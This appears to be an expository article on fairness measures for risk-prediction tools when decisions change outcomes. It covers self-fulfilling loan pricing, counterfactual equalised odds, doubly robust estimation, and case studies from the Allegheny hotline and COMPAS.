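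*Fairness Theatre* (2026) used demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalised odds to evaluate early-warning systems that educational institutions buy from vendors. It found that adjusting a system's outputs could satisfy the fairness measures on a dashboard while leaving the burden of errors unchanged or making it worse. Repeating such a check after advisers have started helping the students on their lists adds a further difficulty because, as in the tutoring example, more effective help produces more false positives.

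### A prediction that fulfils itself

The opposite can happen when a lender uses predictions to set interest rates. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000, recovers nothing from people who default, and wants only to break even. If 10 of every 100 borrowers default, it must charge about 11% interest, because 90 repayments of $1,111 return the $100,000 it lent. If 20 default, it must charge 25%, because it then needs $1,250 from each of the other 80 to recover the same amount.

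Groups A and B are equally risky to lend to. In each group, 10 people in 100 would default at 11% interest and 20 would default at 25%, because the repayments are larger. For years the lender has charged group A 11% and group B 25%, for no good reason. A model trained on its records predicts that 10% of group A and 20% of group B will default. These predictions come true because the lender keeps charging the same rates.

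The lender approved everyone, so no outcomes are missing. It breaks even on both groups, and an auditor would find that predicted and actual default rates match exactly. But half the defaults in group B happened because of the price the lender charged to cover defaults.

Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender could deal with this by predicting default at a given interest rate. That works if the records include similar people who paid different rates. This lender has never charged anyone in group B 11%, so it would have to assume that group B would respond as group A did.

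### How much does the price of a loan affect default?

Comparing borrowers who paid high and low rates doesn't show how the rate itself affects repayment, because lenders charge more to people they already consider risky. Assigning the offers at random isn't quite enough either. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Interest Rates and Consumer Credit in South Africa* reports that higher rates reduced both applications and repayment. Repayment could have fallen partly because different people applied, since those with good alternatives may ignore an expensive offer.

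Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of an interest rate on default from differences among the borrowers who accept it. A South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year mailed offers at randomly chosen rates to 57,533 former customers with good repayment histories, and 4,348 of them borrowed. After approving their applications, the lender surprised some of them with a lower rate than the letter had offered. Customers who had responded to the same offer could therefore pay different rates, and any difference in default between them came from the rate they paid.

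The interest rate on the current loan had a weak effect on repayment. Only one of eight estimates was even marginally significant, and it implied that cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point would reduce the time borrowers spent in arrears by 3%. The lender also promised some customers the same low rate on future loans if they kept up their payments, and these customers defaulted 13% to 21% less than average. Karlan and Zinman's often-quoted estimate that perhaps 13% to 21% of default is due to moral hazard comes from the effect of this promise, not from the current loan's rate. Moral hazard here means that borrowers make less effort to repay when they have less to gain from repaying.

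A larger trial in Mexico did find that interest rates affect default. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment in which a bank randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders to annual rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% for 26 months. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, from a base of 19%. Central bank regulators had predicted a fall of 8.6 points. The cut had no effect on default among the newest borrowers, who were also the most likely to default.

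The example of groups A and B therefore greatly exaggerates the effect. If the Mexican result carried over in proportion, raising the interest rate from 11% to 25% would increase defaults from 10 per hundred to about 11, not 20. Something other than interest rates would have to explain most of a large gap in default rates between two groups. Castellanos and colleagues found that losing a job raised default by 7.6 points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point change in the interest rate over the same period.

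They also found that the two effects were similar per peso. Losing 1,000 pesos of cash flow over 18 months raised default by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points, whether the cause was unemployment, a higher interest rate or a higher minimum payment. The higher interest rate had a small effect because it took little cash from cardholders. A prediction of default could be more self-fulfilling for a loan whose repayments take up much of the borrower's income than for a credit card.

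### When a better-looking model means worse outcomes

Withholding medical treatment can affect people much more than a few percentage points of interest. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

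van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work through a hypothetical case of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital has been treating everyone and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It decides to keep radiotherapy for patients with the best chance of surviving six months. A model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who needed it most.

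The figures below are invented. Survival counts as Y = 1, and the model predicts survival for everyone with a slow-growing tumour.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only people with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| True positive rate | 70 / 110 = 64% | 70 / 90 = 78% |
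| False positive rate | 30 / 90 = 33% | 30 / 110 = 27% |

Twenty more people die, yet both error rates improve. The area under the ROC curve, the usual measure of how well a model tells two outcomes apart, rises from 0.65 to 0.75. Staff who monitored only these figures would think the model had improved.

A model's performance can also fall because the model is helping patients. If a hospital used to treat nobody and starts treating people at high risk, successful treatment makes them harder to distinguish from everyone else. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that the hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Whether a change in accuracy indicates harm or benefit depends on whom the hospital treated before, whom it treats now, and whether the predicted outcome is a good one. Their rules for interpreting the change cover only simple cases, in which the old policy treated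 everyone or no one and the new policy depends on a single yes-or-no characteristic.

Their other main result concerns calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the outcome happens to 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20%. If a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has been useless for deciding on treatment, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for people on whom the treatment has no effect. Groups A and B fit this pattern. The lender's model stayed calibrated because it left the old prices in place.

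A public service's decisions could also change the outcomes it predicts. Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, discuss a plan by Austria's employment service to predict jobseekers' prospects, concentrate support on those with middling prospects, and give less to those with very good or very poor ones. Having care obligations lowered a person's predicted chance of finding work, and only women could be recorded as having them. If the service withheld help from women because the model predicted poor prospects for them, they might stay unemployed longer, which would confirm the prediction. Zezulka and Genin propose estimating in advance whether such a policy would widen the gap between men's and women's re-employment rates, an approach they call prospective fairness.

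### Fair when trained, unfair when deployed

Mishler and Dalmasso showed in general terms how a tool can satisfy a fairness measure on old data and violate it in use. They write R for the tool's prediction, since the final decision D often belongs to a human, and calculate the error rates by comparing R with Y. They also assume that the population stays exactly the same, including how each person would respond to each decision. Only the rate of treatment changes:

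P_t(Y = 1 | W) = (1 − π_t(W)) × μ⁰(W) + π_t(W) × μ¹(W)

W stands for everything about a person that affects both the decision and the outcome, and t is the period, either before or after deployment. The probability of treatment is π_t(W). The probability that Y = 1 is μ⁰(W) without treatment and μ¹(W) with it. These two probabilities have no subscript t because they are the same in both periods.

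If we assume that a tutor would help every boy as it did the 20, then μ⁰ is 1 and μ¹ is 0 for the boys who were going to fail. Before the school used the predictor, it tutored none of them, so π was 0 and their probability of failing was 1. Afterwards it tutored half of them, so π was 0.5 and the probability fell to 0.5. For the girls, π stayed at 0.

Mishler and Dalmasso then simulated loan applicants, with Y = 1 meaning that the applicant becomes a homeowner. The applicants are split equally into two groups by sex, and 80% of group 0 have a high income, compared with 60% of group 1.

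| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the loan | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of owning a home without the loan | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of owning a home with the loan (odds multiplied by 10) | 98% | 81% |

By the formula, 94% of high-income applicants become homeowners (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 98%), compared with 45% of low-income applicants.

One of their two tools predicts home ownership from a random number with no connection to income, sex or anything else. It predicts ownership for 31% of applicants in each group, whether or not they go on to own a home, so both demographic parity and equalised odds hold. After deployment, lenders approve more people in group 1 for whom the tool predicts ownership, perhaps as a form of affirmative action. The simulation multiplies these people's odds of approval by anything from 1 to 10,000. At the upper end, lenders approve practically all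 of them, compared with 60% before. The parameters then imply these rates:

| | Group 0, before and after | Group 1, before | Group 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to own a home | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| True positive rate | 31% | 31% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 31% | 31% | 14% |

Demographic parity still holds because it depends only on the predictions, which haven't changed. Equalised odds no longer hold because the true positive rate is calculated among people who became homeowners and the false positive rate among those who didn't, and the extra loans changed who belonged to each category in group 1 alone. The predictions were random numbers, but because lenders acted on them, they came to predict who would own a home in group 1.

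The other tool uses only income, and predicts that high-income applicants will own homes and low-income applicants won't. Before deployment, each prediction is equally reliable in both groups, and about 55% of the predictions that someone won't own a home are correct. Lenders then approve more low-income applicants in group 1. If they approved all of them, only 19% of these predictions would be correct in that group, compared with 55% in group 0. The predictions are self-defeating, and the tool appears less accurate the more the loans help people buy homes.

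Mishler and Dalmasso's examples are simulations, so they show that the problem can arise but not how often it does. Zezulka and Genin go further, writing that satisfying such a measure in training "virtually ensures" violating it after deployment. The formula doesn't establish that, because changes in treatment can balance out. If the school had tutored 20 flagged girls as successfully as the 20 boys, the false positive rate would have been 25% for both groups, and equalised odds would still have held.

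Demographic parity isn't necessarily a better measure. Some researchers recommend it for these settings because it doesn't involve outcomes, but that also limits what it can reveal. The school flagged 40 boys and 40 girls, which satisfied demographic parity even though only the boys got tutors. Mishler and Dalmasso propose replacing the observed outcome with the one each person would have had under a single fixed decision, which a change in treatment rates can't affect.

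### Which measures survive depends on what changes

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that equalised odds are stable and demographic parity drifts. But it studies a different change, in which an outcome becomes more or less common in a group while people with that outcome look the same as before. In a recession, more people might default, but their files would still resemble those of earlier defaulters.

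The earlier lender satisfied equalised odds while approving 70% of group a and 55% of group b. If a recession cut the share of group b who would repay from 50% to 40%, the lender would approve only 50% of group b, but its error rates wouldn't change. This assumes that repayers and defaulters each have the same mix of records as before. Tutoring breaks that assumption, because the boys who passed because of it still had the records of students likely to fail. An analyst therefore needs to know why outcomes changed before deciding which measure to trust.

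People may also change their behaviour before a decision is made, because they know what depends on it. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use this to re-examine the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision, which arises only when the outcome is more common in one group than another. In their model, an institution first equalises the error rates, using randomisation as Hardt and colleagues did. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties attached to its decisions until both groups behave well at the same rate. The two groups' confusion matrices become identical, so equalised odds and predictive parity both hold.

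The drawback is that the same decision may need to have different consequences for different groups, such as a larger fine or a smaller benefit. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, but don't recommend a particular scheme. They show that equal consequences are only sometimes compatible with the two statistical measures.

Two other papers cover what happens when a model's effects build up. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a model that has stabilized after repeated retraining can still be much less accurate for one group. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine whether the price of fairness that a lender calculates on old data still holds after its decisions have changed applicants' credit scores.

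In one model, repaying a loan raises a person's score and defaulting lowers it. A lender chooses how to weigh fairness against its own losses. On old data, more fairness always increases those losses. But lending to more people in a disadvantaged group can improve their scores enough to make them better customers later, and the fairer policy may then be better for the lender too. For policies that never lower any group's approval rate, this happens if applicants on whom the lender would break even become less costly to it after getting a loan than after being refused one. The result depends on how scores respond to loans, which a lender would have to know or assume.

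The lender's gain isn't necessarily good for applicants. If the lender's performance measure penalizes each refusal of someone who would have repaid, the expected penalty for refusing a person is proportional to that person's chance of repaying, so it falls when refused applicants become less likely to repay. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender's measured performance can improve in this way because the people it serves have become less creditworthy.

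## Can the measures be restated in terms of what would have happened?

Mishler and Dalmasso propose replacing the recorded outcome with the one a person would have had under a fixed decision. This relies on what statisticians call potential outcomes. A loan applicant has one for each decision: Y¹, the outcome if the lender approves the application, and Y⁰, the outcome if it refuses. The lender sees only the outcome that goes with its decision, but the decision doesn't change either one.

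Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, used potential outcomes to redefine the standard measures. For a lender, the two error rates become:

- Counterfactual true positive rate: P(D = 1 | Y¹ = 1, A = a). Of the people in group a who would repay if they got a loan, this is the share the lender approves.
- Counterfactual false positive rate: P(D = 1 | Y¹ = 0, A = a). Of the people in group a who would default if they got a loan, this is the share the lender approves.

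Counterfactual equalised odds holds when both rates are the same in every group. Counterfactual equality of opportunity requires only the true positive rates to match.

For lending, the new definitions mostly make explicit what the confusion matrix already meant, since its bottom row counted refused applicants who "would have repaid", and the numbers in that row are still missing. For courts and schools, the new definitions change the measured rates. With release as the fixed decision, the earlier bail tool has a true positive rate of 67% instead of zero and a false positive rate of 14% instead of 33%, no matter whom the court detains. The school's predictor has no errors under the new definitions.

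### Choosing the reference decision

An analyst has to choose which decision to hold fixed. Coston and colleagues argue that most risk assessment tools have a natural baseline, usually to do nothing. Child-welfare hotline workers want to know what will happen if they don't investigate, and a court wants to know what a defendant will do if released. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) adds that hotline workers must investigate whenever a child is in apparent danger, regardless of how likely the investigation is to help.

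In lending, the reference decision has to be approval. A refused applicant has no loan to repay, so Y⁰ has no meaning when the outcome is repayment. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) similarly uses admission as the reference decision for college applicants, where the outcome is whether an applicant would get a degree if admitted. Y⁰ does exist in that case, because a rejected applicant might graduate from another college, but the paper's definition doesn't use it.

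Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object to using only one potential outcome. They argue that a decision-maker should treat people alike if the decision would affect them alike, which depends on both potential outcomes. In their example, a judge detains some defendants from two groups. The example allows for detained defendants committing new crimes, which Imai and Jiang had found in real data.

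| When the person would commit a new crime | Group A: detained | Group B: detained |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the judge decides | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Only if released | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Only if detained | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Never | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The judge detains the same share of both groups in every row, so the decisions satisfy what Imai and Jiang call principal fairness. But they fail counterfactual equalised odds, because among everyone who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 people (66%) in group A and 160 of 260 (62%) in group B. The rates differ because group A has relatively more people who would commit a crime whether detained or released, and the judge detains these people more often than those who would commit a crime only if released.

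The two measures agree if the decision doesn't change anyone's outcome. The objection therefore has little force for a lender that predicts repayment, because the applicants it refuses have no loan to repay. It matters more if the outcome is something like a household's finances, which Imai and Jiang mention, because a loan may help some families but harm others.

Principal fairness is difficult to apply in practice because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Mishler and colleagues give this as their reason for using only one outcome in their definitions. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, partly avoid the difficulty by evaluating a policy's overall benefit instead of its error rates. They assign a value to each decision for each of the four types of people in the table. They can then estimate a policy's average value without knowing anyone's type, provided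 that the value of a decision is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome.

Imai and colleagues criticise ordinary risk scores for ignoring what happens if the decision-maker intervenes. But they acknowledge that, with only two decisions and two outcomes, any set of values that takes into account the outcome of the decision not taken is equivalent to one that ignores it. Their approach therefore adds most when there are more than two options, such as release, low bail, high bail and detention.

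### A different kind of counterfactual

The phrase "counterfactual fairness" usually refers to a different idea, that a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced the phrase in 2017. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives the example of a woman with a test score of 59 who would have scored 50 if she had been a man. Counterfactual fairness requires a college to give her the same chance of admission as she would have had as a man with a score of 50.

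Counterfactual equalised odds are defined by varying the decision for the same person. A lender using them would ask whether a particular woman would repay if it approved her. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, the lender would ask whether it would still have approved her if she had been a man, with the income and credit history she would then have had.

Coston and colleagues think the second approach can do harm when the purpose is to help people. Suppose a girl is likely to fail a course because her parents and teachers have supported her less than they would have supported a boy. She might have passed if she had been a boy, so a school that judged her as if she were one might not give her a tutor. It is also difficult to estimate what would have happened, because a person's group may have affected almost everything in their file. In a college admissions example by Nilforoshan and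 colleagues, counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test scores.

### What an analyst has to assume

The records never contain Y¹ for people the lender refused, so Coston et al. and Mishler et al. rely on three standard assumptions to estimate counterfactual error rates from the records.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision the person received: Y = D × Y¹ + (1 − D) × Y⁰. It also rules out one person's decision affecting another person's outcome. Coston and colleagues considered this reasonable for the hotline, where they treated all the children in a family as having received the same decision. In lending, this assumption could fail for a couple who apply separately but share a budget. Consistency also treats approval as a single decision, although lenders approve people at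 different interest rates.

Coston and colleagues also assume, as Kallus and Zhou did, that no unmeasured factor affects both the decision and the outcome, so that approved and refused applicants with the same records would be equally likely to repay a loan. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption, but defend it for the hotline by arguing that the records contain most of what the call screeners use.

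This assumption is unusually well supported in the Utah study in *Triage Score* because judges made their first bail decisions from paper files, without a hearing. Imai and colleagues obtained those files for 9,855 cases, including the arresting officers' written statements. The study randomly assigned whether judges saw a risk score, but it didn't randomly assign bail, so estimating the effects of bail still depended on the files being complete.

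Lenders are rarely in this position, because their files don't record interviews or competitors' offers. Rambachan and colleagues tested how much this matters in the Commonwealth Bank of Australia data by varying their limit on how much default rates could differ between people with similar records who had loans and those who didn't.

If people without loans were as likely to default as people with loans, the area under the ROC curve for a typical credit score was 0.637. If they could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, it could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. One comparison between groups was less sensitive to this assumption. The score's average squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with higher incomes, and this gap could disappear only if people without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default.

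The last assumption, which statisticians call positivity or overlap, is that everyone had some chance of receiving the reference decision. A strict cut-off violates this assumption. For example, a lender that refuses everyone who scores below 620 has no similar borrowers from whom to estimate the chance that an applicant with a score of 580 would repay. Rambachan and colleagues' ranges allow for unmeasured causes but still depend on this assumption.

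For the hotline, Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out calls where the decision was practically certain, because nobody needs a risk score to make those decisions. Mishler and colleagues did this with the same data, removing the roughly 20% of calls that had more than a 99% chance of an investigation. A lender that did the same would remove the people it always refuses, who may include most of its false negatives.

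The last two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together in lending. An automated cut-off uses only recorded information, so there are no unmeasured causes of the decision, but people below the cut-off have no chance of approval. Loan officers who use their own judgment may approve some people at every score, but they probably do so because they know something that isn't in the file.

### The doubly robust estimator

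If the assumptions hold, an analyst could estimate everyone's chance of repaying with a model trained on borrowers. Alternatively, the analyst could give more weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants. Both papers recommend combining these methods in what statisticians call a doubly robust estimator. Coston and colleagues wrote it for settings where the reference is no intervention. With approval as the reference, each applicant gets this number:

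φ = μ(X) + [D / π(X)] × (Y − μ(X))

X stands for the applicant's records, and the parts of the formula are:

- μ(X) is the estimated chance that someone with these records would repay if approved. A model learns it from past borrowers.
- Y − μ(X) is the difference between what a borrower did and what the model expected. It is positive for people who repaid and negative for people who defaulted.
- π(X) is the estimated chance that the lender would approve someone with these records.
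- D / π(X) is zero for refused applicants, so for them φ is just μ(X). For a borrower who had a 25% chance of approval it is 4, because that person stands in for four applicants.

Suppose 100 applicants have thin credit files. The lender approved 25 of them, and 15 of those (60%) repaid. A badly fitted model sets μ at 70%, so its estimates add up to 70 applicants who would repay. The correction is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 for each of the 15 who repaid and 4 × −0.7 = −2.8 for each of the 10 who defaulted. The corrections add up to 18 − 28 = −10, which lowers the total to 60.

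If μ is right, at 60%, but π is wrong, at 50% instead of 25%, the corrections are 0.8 for each repayer and −1.2 for each defaulter. These cancel out, and the total is again 60. The estimator is called doubly robust because it needs only one of the two models to be right. If μ is 70% and π is 50%, both are wrong and the total is 65, which is still closer to the correct 60 than the 70 that μ gives alone. The estimate's error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate.

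To get the counterfactual true positive rate of a new model, the analyst adds up φ for the people it would approve and divides by the total of φ for everyone. The false positive rate is calculated the same way, with 1 − φ in place of φ. Suppose another 100 applicants have strong files. The lender approved 80 of them and 72 repaid, so an estimated 90 of the 100 would repay. If the new model approves everyone with a strong file and nobody with a thin one, its true positive rate is 90 / 150, or 60%, and its false positive rate is 10 / 50, or 20%. Calculated from past borrowers alone, the rates would be 83% and 44%.

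This estimator protects against badly fitted models, but not against false assumptions. Suppose the lender had interviewed the people with thin files and picked the best risks, and only 40% of those it refused would have repaid. The true total would be 45 of 100, but the estimator would still give 60. A few unusual loans can also dominate the result when the chance of approval was small, because a borrower who had a 1% chance counts 100 times. Below a strict cut-off there are no borrowers to correct the model, so the estimate relies entirely on extrapolation from people with higher scores.

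### Equal on record, unequal underneath

Coston and colleagues proved that a tool satisfying equalised odds on recorded outcomes also satisfies the counterfactual version only if a particular balance condition holds. Their proof doesn't require the assumption about unmeasured causes. In this result and the studies below, Y = 1 means the bad outcome, the reference is no intervention, and a false negative is someone the tool rates as low risk who would have the bad outcome without help.

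Observed error rates combine untreated people, whose recorded outcome is the reference outcome, with treated people, whose recorded outcome the treatment may have changed. The balance condition requires the effects of this mixture to cancel out between the groups, as they would have if the school had helped as many girls as boys.

Coston and colleagues list conditions that would guarantee a balance. The groups must have the same rate of bad outcomes, both as recorded and as they would be without treatment. People with the same prediction and the same reference outcome must have the same chance of treatment across groups, and the combined pattern of predictions, treatments and outcomes under treatment must also match. They think this is unlikely to hold where a group gets more treatment than its risk explains. It could still hold if the numbers happened to cancel out, but there is usually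 no reason to expect that.

This theorem covers settings where everyone has a recorded outcome. When a lender's records lack some outcomes, the closest equivalent is Kallus and Zhou's result on residual unfairness.

Coston and colleagues tested what happens when an analyst equalises the observed rates anyway. They simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same risk of a bad outcome, which averaged 40% without treatment. Treatment cut the risk by 90% in both groups, but 71% of one group received it and 40% of the other. They used a model to estimate each person's risk without treatment, then adjusted the model's scores with an existing method to equalise the observed error rates.

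The rates in the table are averages of scores, so someone with a score of 40% who would have the bad outcome counts as 0.6 of a false negative.

| | More-treated group, before | Less-treated group, before | More-treated group, after | Less-treated group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed false negative rate | 58% | 56% | 63% | 63% |
| Observed false positive rate | 39% | 39% | 35% | 35% |
| Counterfactual false negative rate | 50% | 50% | 58% | 64% |
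| Counterfactual false positive rate | 33% | 33% | 30% | 34% |

The original scores were already fair by the counterfactual measure. Adjusting them to remove a two-point gap in the observed false negative rates created a six-point gap in the counterfactual rates and increased false negatives in both groups. The less-treated group fared worse than the other, and because treatment was beneficial, the adjustment added to that group's existing disadvantage.

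The gap can be larger if treatment is more common in the group with greater need. Mishler and colleagues simulated a school where this was true. Their parameters imply that, if tutoring always worked, a predictor with equal observed error rates for both groups would flag 38% of the minority students who needed a tutor and 52% of the other students who needed one.

### The Allegheny County hotline

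Coston and colleagues also used records of more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Each record had over 1,000 pieces of information about the call and the people involved. The outcome was whether someone called the hotline about the family again within six months. They trained one model on all the calls and another only on calls that staff hadn't investigated. The first, which they call observational, predicts what happened under past decisions. The second, which they call counterfactual, predicts what would happen without an investigation.

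The observational model did better than the counterfactual model when tested against recorded outcomes. The two were about equal on calls without an investigation, and the counterfactual model was better by the doubly robust estimates. The observational model underestimated the risk to families whom an investigation had helped, because their records showed no further calls.

The doubly robust estimates showed that the counterfactual model was well calibrated for both Black and white families. The recorded outcomes also made it seem poorly calibrated across racial groups, because Black families were more likely to be investigated and investigations reduced further calls.

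Nobody knows what would have happened without the investigations, so Coston and colleagues looked for outside evidence. They checked how the models rated children whom social workers later placed outside the home, presumably some of the most serious cases. The hotline investigated about half of its calls. If it had used the counterfactual model to choose the same number, it would have found 73% of these children, compared with about 50% if it had used the observational model or chosen at random.

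The area under the ROC curve for predicting placement was 0.62 for the counterfactual model and 0.48 for the observational one, where random scores would get 0.5. This is good evidence against the observational model, though 0.62 is only a modest score. Placement is also an imperfect check, because social workers decide it and it is recorded only for families they investigated.

The study doesn't show whether adjusting for equalised odds would have helped or harmed families in Allegheny County. Coston and colleagues didn't try the adjustment on the hotline data, because the error rates there were already similar across racial groups.

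### Adjusting an existing tool

Mishler and colleagues developed a method that makes an existing tool satisfy counterfactual equalised odds. Like Hardt and colleagues, they adjust the tool's output without changing the tool itself. The tool labels each person high or low risk, and the method randomly changes some labels, using four probabilities, one for each combination of group and label.

To choose the four probabilities, the analyst first uses the doubly robust estimator to estimate the tool's counterfactual error rates in each group. The analyst then sets the largest acceptable gap between the groups and decides how much weight to give a false positive relative to a false negative. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, is used to find the probabilities that meet these limits with the smallest weighted total of errors. The detailed records are needed only for these calculations.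 Afterwards, the adjusted tool uses only a person's group and original label, which makes the method practical for proprietary tools whose workings the analyst can't see.

Mishler and colleagues tried this on COMPAS scores for 5,278 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The reference decision was release, which they defined as leaving jail within three days of arrest. They limited the gap in each error rate to five percentage points.

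| | Original scores | Adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 43% | 39% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 24% | 42% |
| False negative rate, Black defendants | 30% | 36% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 53% | 41% |
| All errors | 36% | 39% |

The adjustment changed 9% of the labels and raised the overall error rate by three points. Removing the gaps completely would have changed nearly 20% of the labels and raised the error rate by about four points. In one simulation, exact equality raised the error rate more, from 24% to 34%.

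The overall increase was three points, but the changes were large for some people. The method randomly moved 9% of high-risk Black defendants to low risk and 23% of low-risk white defendants to high risk. Much of the narrowing in false positive rates came from wrongly labelling more white defendants as high risk.

Mishler and colleagues present the COMPAS results mainly as an illustration. Besides race and the COMPAS label, they had only each defendant's sex, age group, number of prior crimes and type of charge (felony or misdemeanour). Judges probably knew more than that, so the assumption about unmeasured causes is hard to defend.

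The method can also fail when one kind of error is much worse than the other. On the Allegheny hotline data, it labelled everyone high risk once a false negative counted more than twice as much as a false positive, and practically everyone low risk once a false positive counted more than one and a half times as much as a false negative. Treating everyone identically satisfies counterfactual equalised odds, but makes the tool useless. Lenders could have this problem because they often lose far more on a bad loan than they earn on a good one, as in Hardt and colleagues' example. Hardt and colleagues could use the full range of scores, whereas this method has only two labels. Mishler and colleagues say that, where no tool exists yet, it would be better to build the fairness requirement into the model from the start.

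Even a successful adjustment only makes the tool's labels satisfy the measure. A judge may ignore the labels or combine them with other information that favours one group. Mishler and colleagues write that the fairness of predictions should be secondary to the fairness of the decisions people make with them.

### Does everyone lose?

Nilforoshan and colleagues make a more general criticism, using the example of a college that has limited places and wants to produce graduates and have a diverse student body. They prove that, for almost every possible population and any policy satisfying counterfactual equalised odds, there is another policy that everyone with these aims would prefer, however much weight they give to diversity. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the college could have produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group by dropping the requirement.

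If the college uses one threshold per group, both rates will match only by coincidence. Hardt and colleagues had to use randomisation for a similar reason. But using one threshold per group serves the college best, because it then admits the applicants in each group who are most likely to graduate. To make both rates match, the college has to reject some stronger applicants and admit weaker ones from the same group.

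Nilforoshan and colleagues show that ordinary equalised odds have the same problem, so it doesn't come from using potential outcomes. Their argument counts less against equality of opportunity, which the college can satisfy with one threshold per group. The theorem also applies only if a policy is judged by who graduates and how diverse the college is. Someone who thinks equally capable applicants deserve the same chance of admission, whatever their group, might accept fewer graduates to achieve that.

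## Is what a refused applicant would have done the right thing to compare?

The argument for counterfactual equalised odds, and for the looser counterfactual equality of opportunity, has three premises:

- For every applicant, including those the lender refused, there is a fact about whether that person would repay a loan.
- The lender's decision doesn't change that fact, so it is a fixed standard for judging the decision.
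- Treating groups fairly means making mistakes, judged by that standard, at the same rate in each group.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that such facts exist and the claim that fairness is about mistakes.

### A loan that nobody offered

Whether a refused applicant would have repaid depends on the loan's terms. Suppose a woman who can spare $250 a month asks for $10,000, and the lender refuses her without setting terms. At 10% interest over five years, the payments would be $212 a month, which she could afford. They would be $323 at 10% over three years and $265 at 20% over five years, and she couldn't afford either.

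The same problem arises for any treatment that comes in many versions. *On the trasductive arguments in statistics* (2010) notes that medical researchers typically pick a dose and duration arbitrarily from a continuous range, and asks whether each patient must then have a continuum of potential outcomes. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) states the related assumption that a potential outcome doesn't depend on how the person came to receive the treatment. In lending, this assumption would fail if a bank demanded a guarantor from applicants it approved reluctantly.

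The choice of loan terms can determine which group seems worse off. In an invented example, a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants in each group, and 450 of those 500 would repay the loan whether the term was three years or five.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would repay a three-year loan | 100 | 200 |
| Refused, would repay a five-year loan | 250 | 200 |
| True positive rate, three-year loan | 82% | 69% |
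| True positive rate, five-year loan | 64% | 69% |

One could make the question clearer by asking whether each applicant would repay a standard loan, such as $10,000 over five years at 10%. But the lender's records are less direct evidence about that, because many of its borrowers had other terms. Interest rates had only a small effect on default in the Mexican credit card trial, so modest differences in the rate may not matter much. Differences in the amount or length of the loan could matter more.

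Using a standard contract for every applicant prevents a lender from justifying refusals with its own high rates. If an analyst instead used the terms the lender would have offered each person, the lender could quote one group such high rates that more of its members would default, and then count them as people it was right to refuse.

### Repayment as a matter of chance

Even with exact terms, repayment may depend on things that happen after the loan begins, such as losing a job. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) discusses whether a counterfactual statement has a definite truth value, and philosophers disagree. Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals implies that either the woman would have repaid or she would have defaulted, even if nothing settles which. On David Lewis's theory, both statements are false if she repays in some of the situations most like the actual one and defaults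 in others.

*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that potential outcomes could be real only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determined everything that followed. Even then, it says, nobody has the information to work out what would happen, so predictions have to be probabilities. Some models of lending leave open whether refused applicants have such outcomes. For example, Valdrighi and colleagues designed their method for long-term fairness to cover both the case where the outcome exists for everyone but is hidden for refused applicants and the case where it is undefined unless the lender approves the loan.

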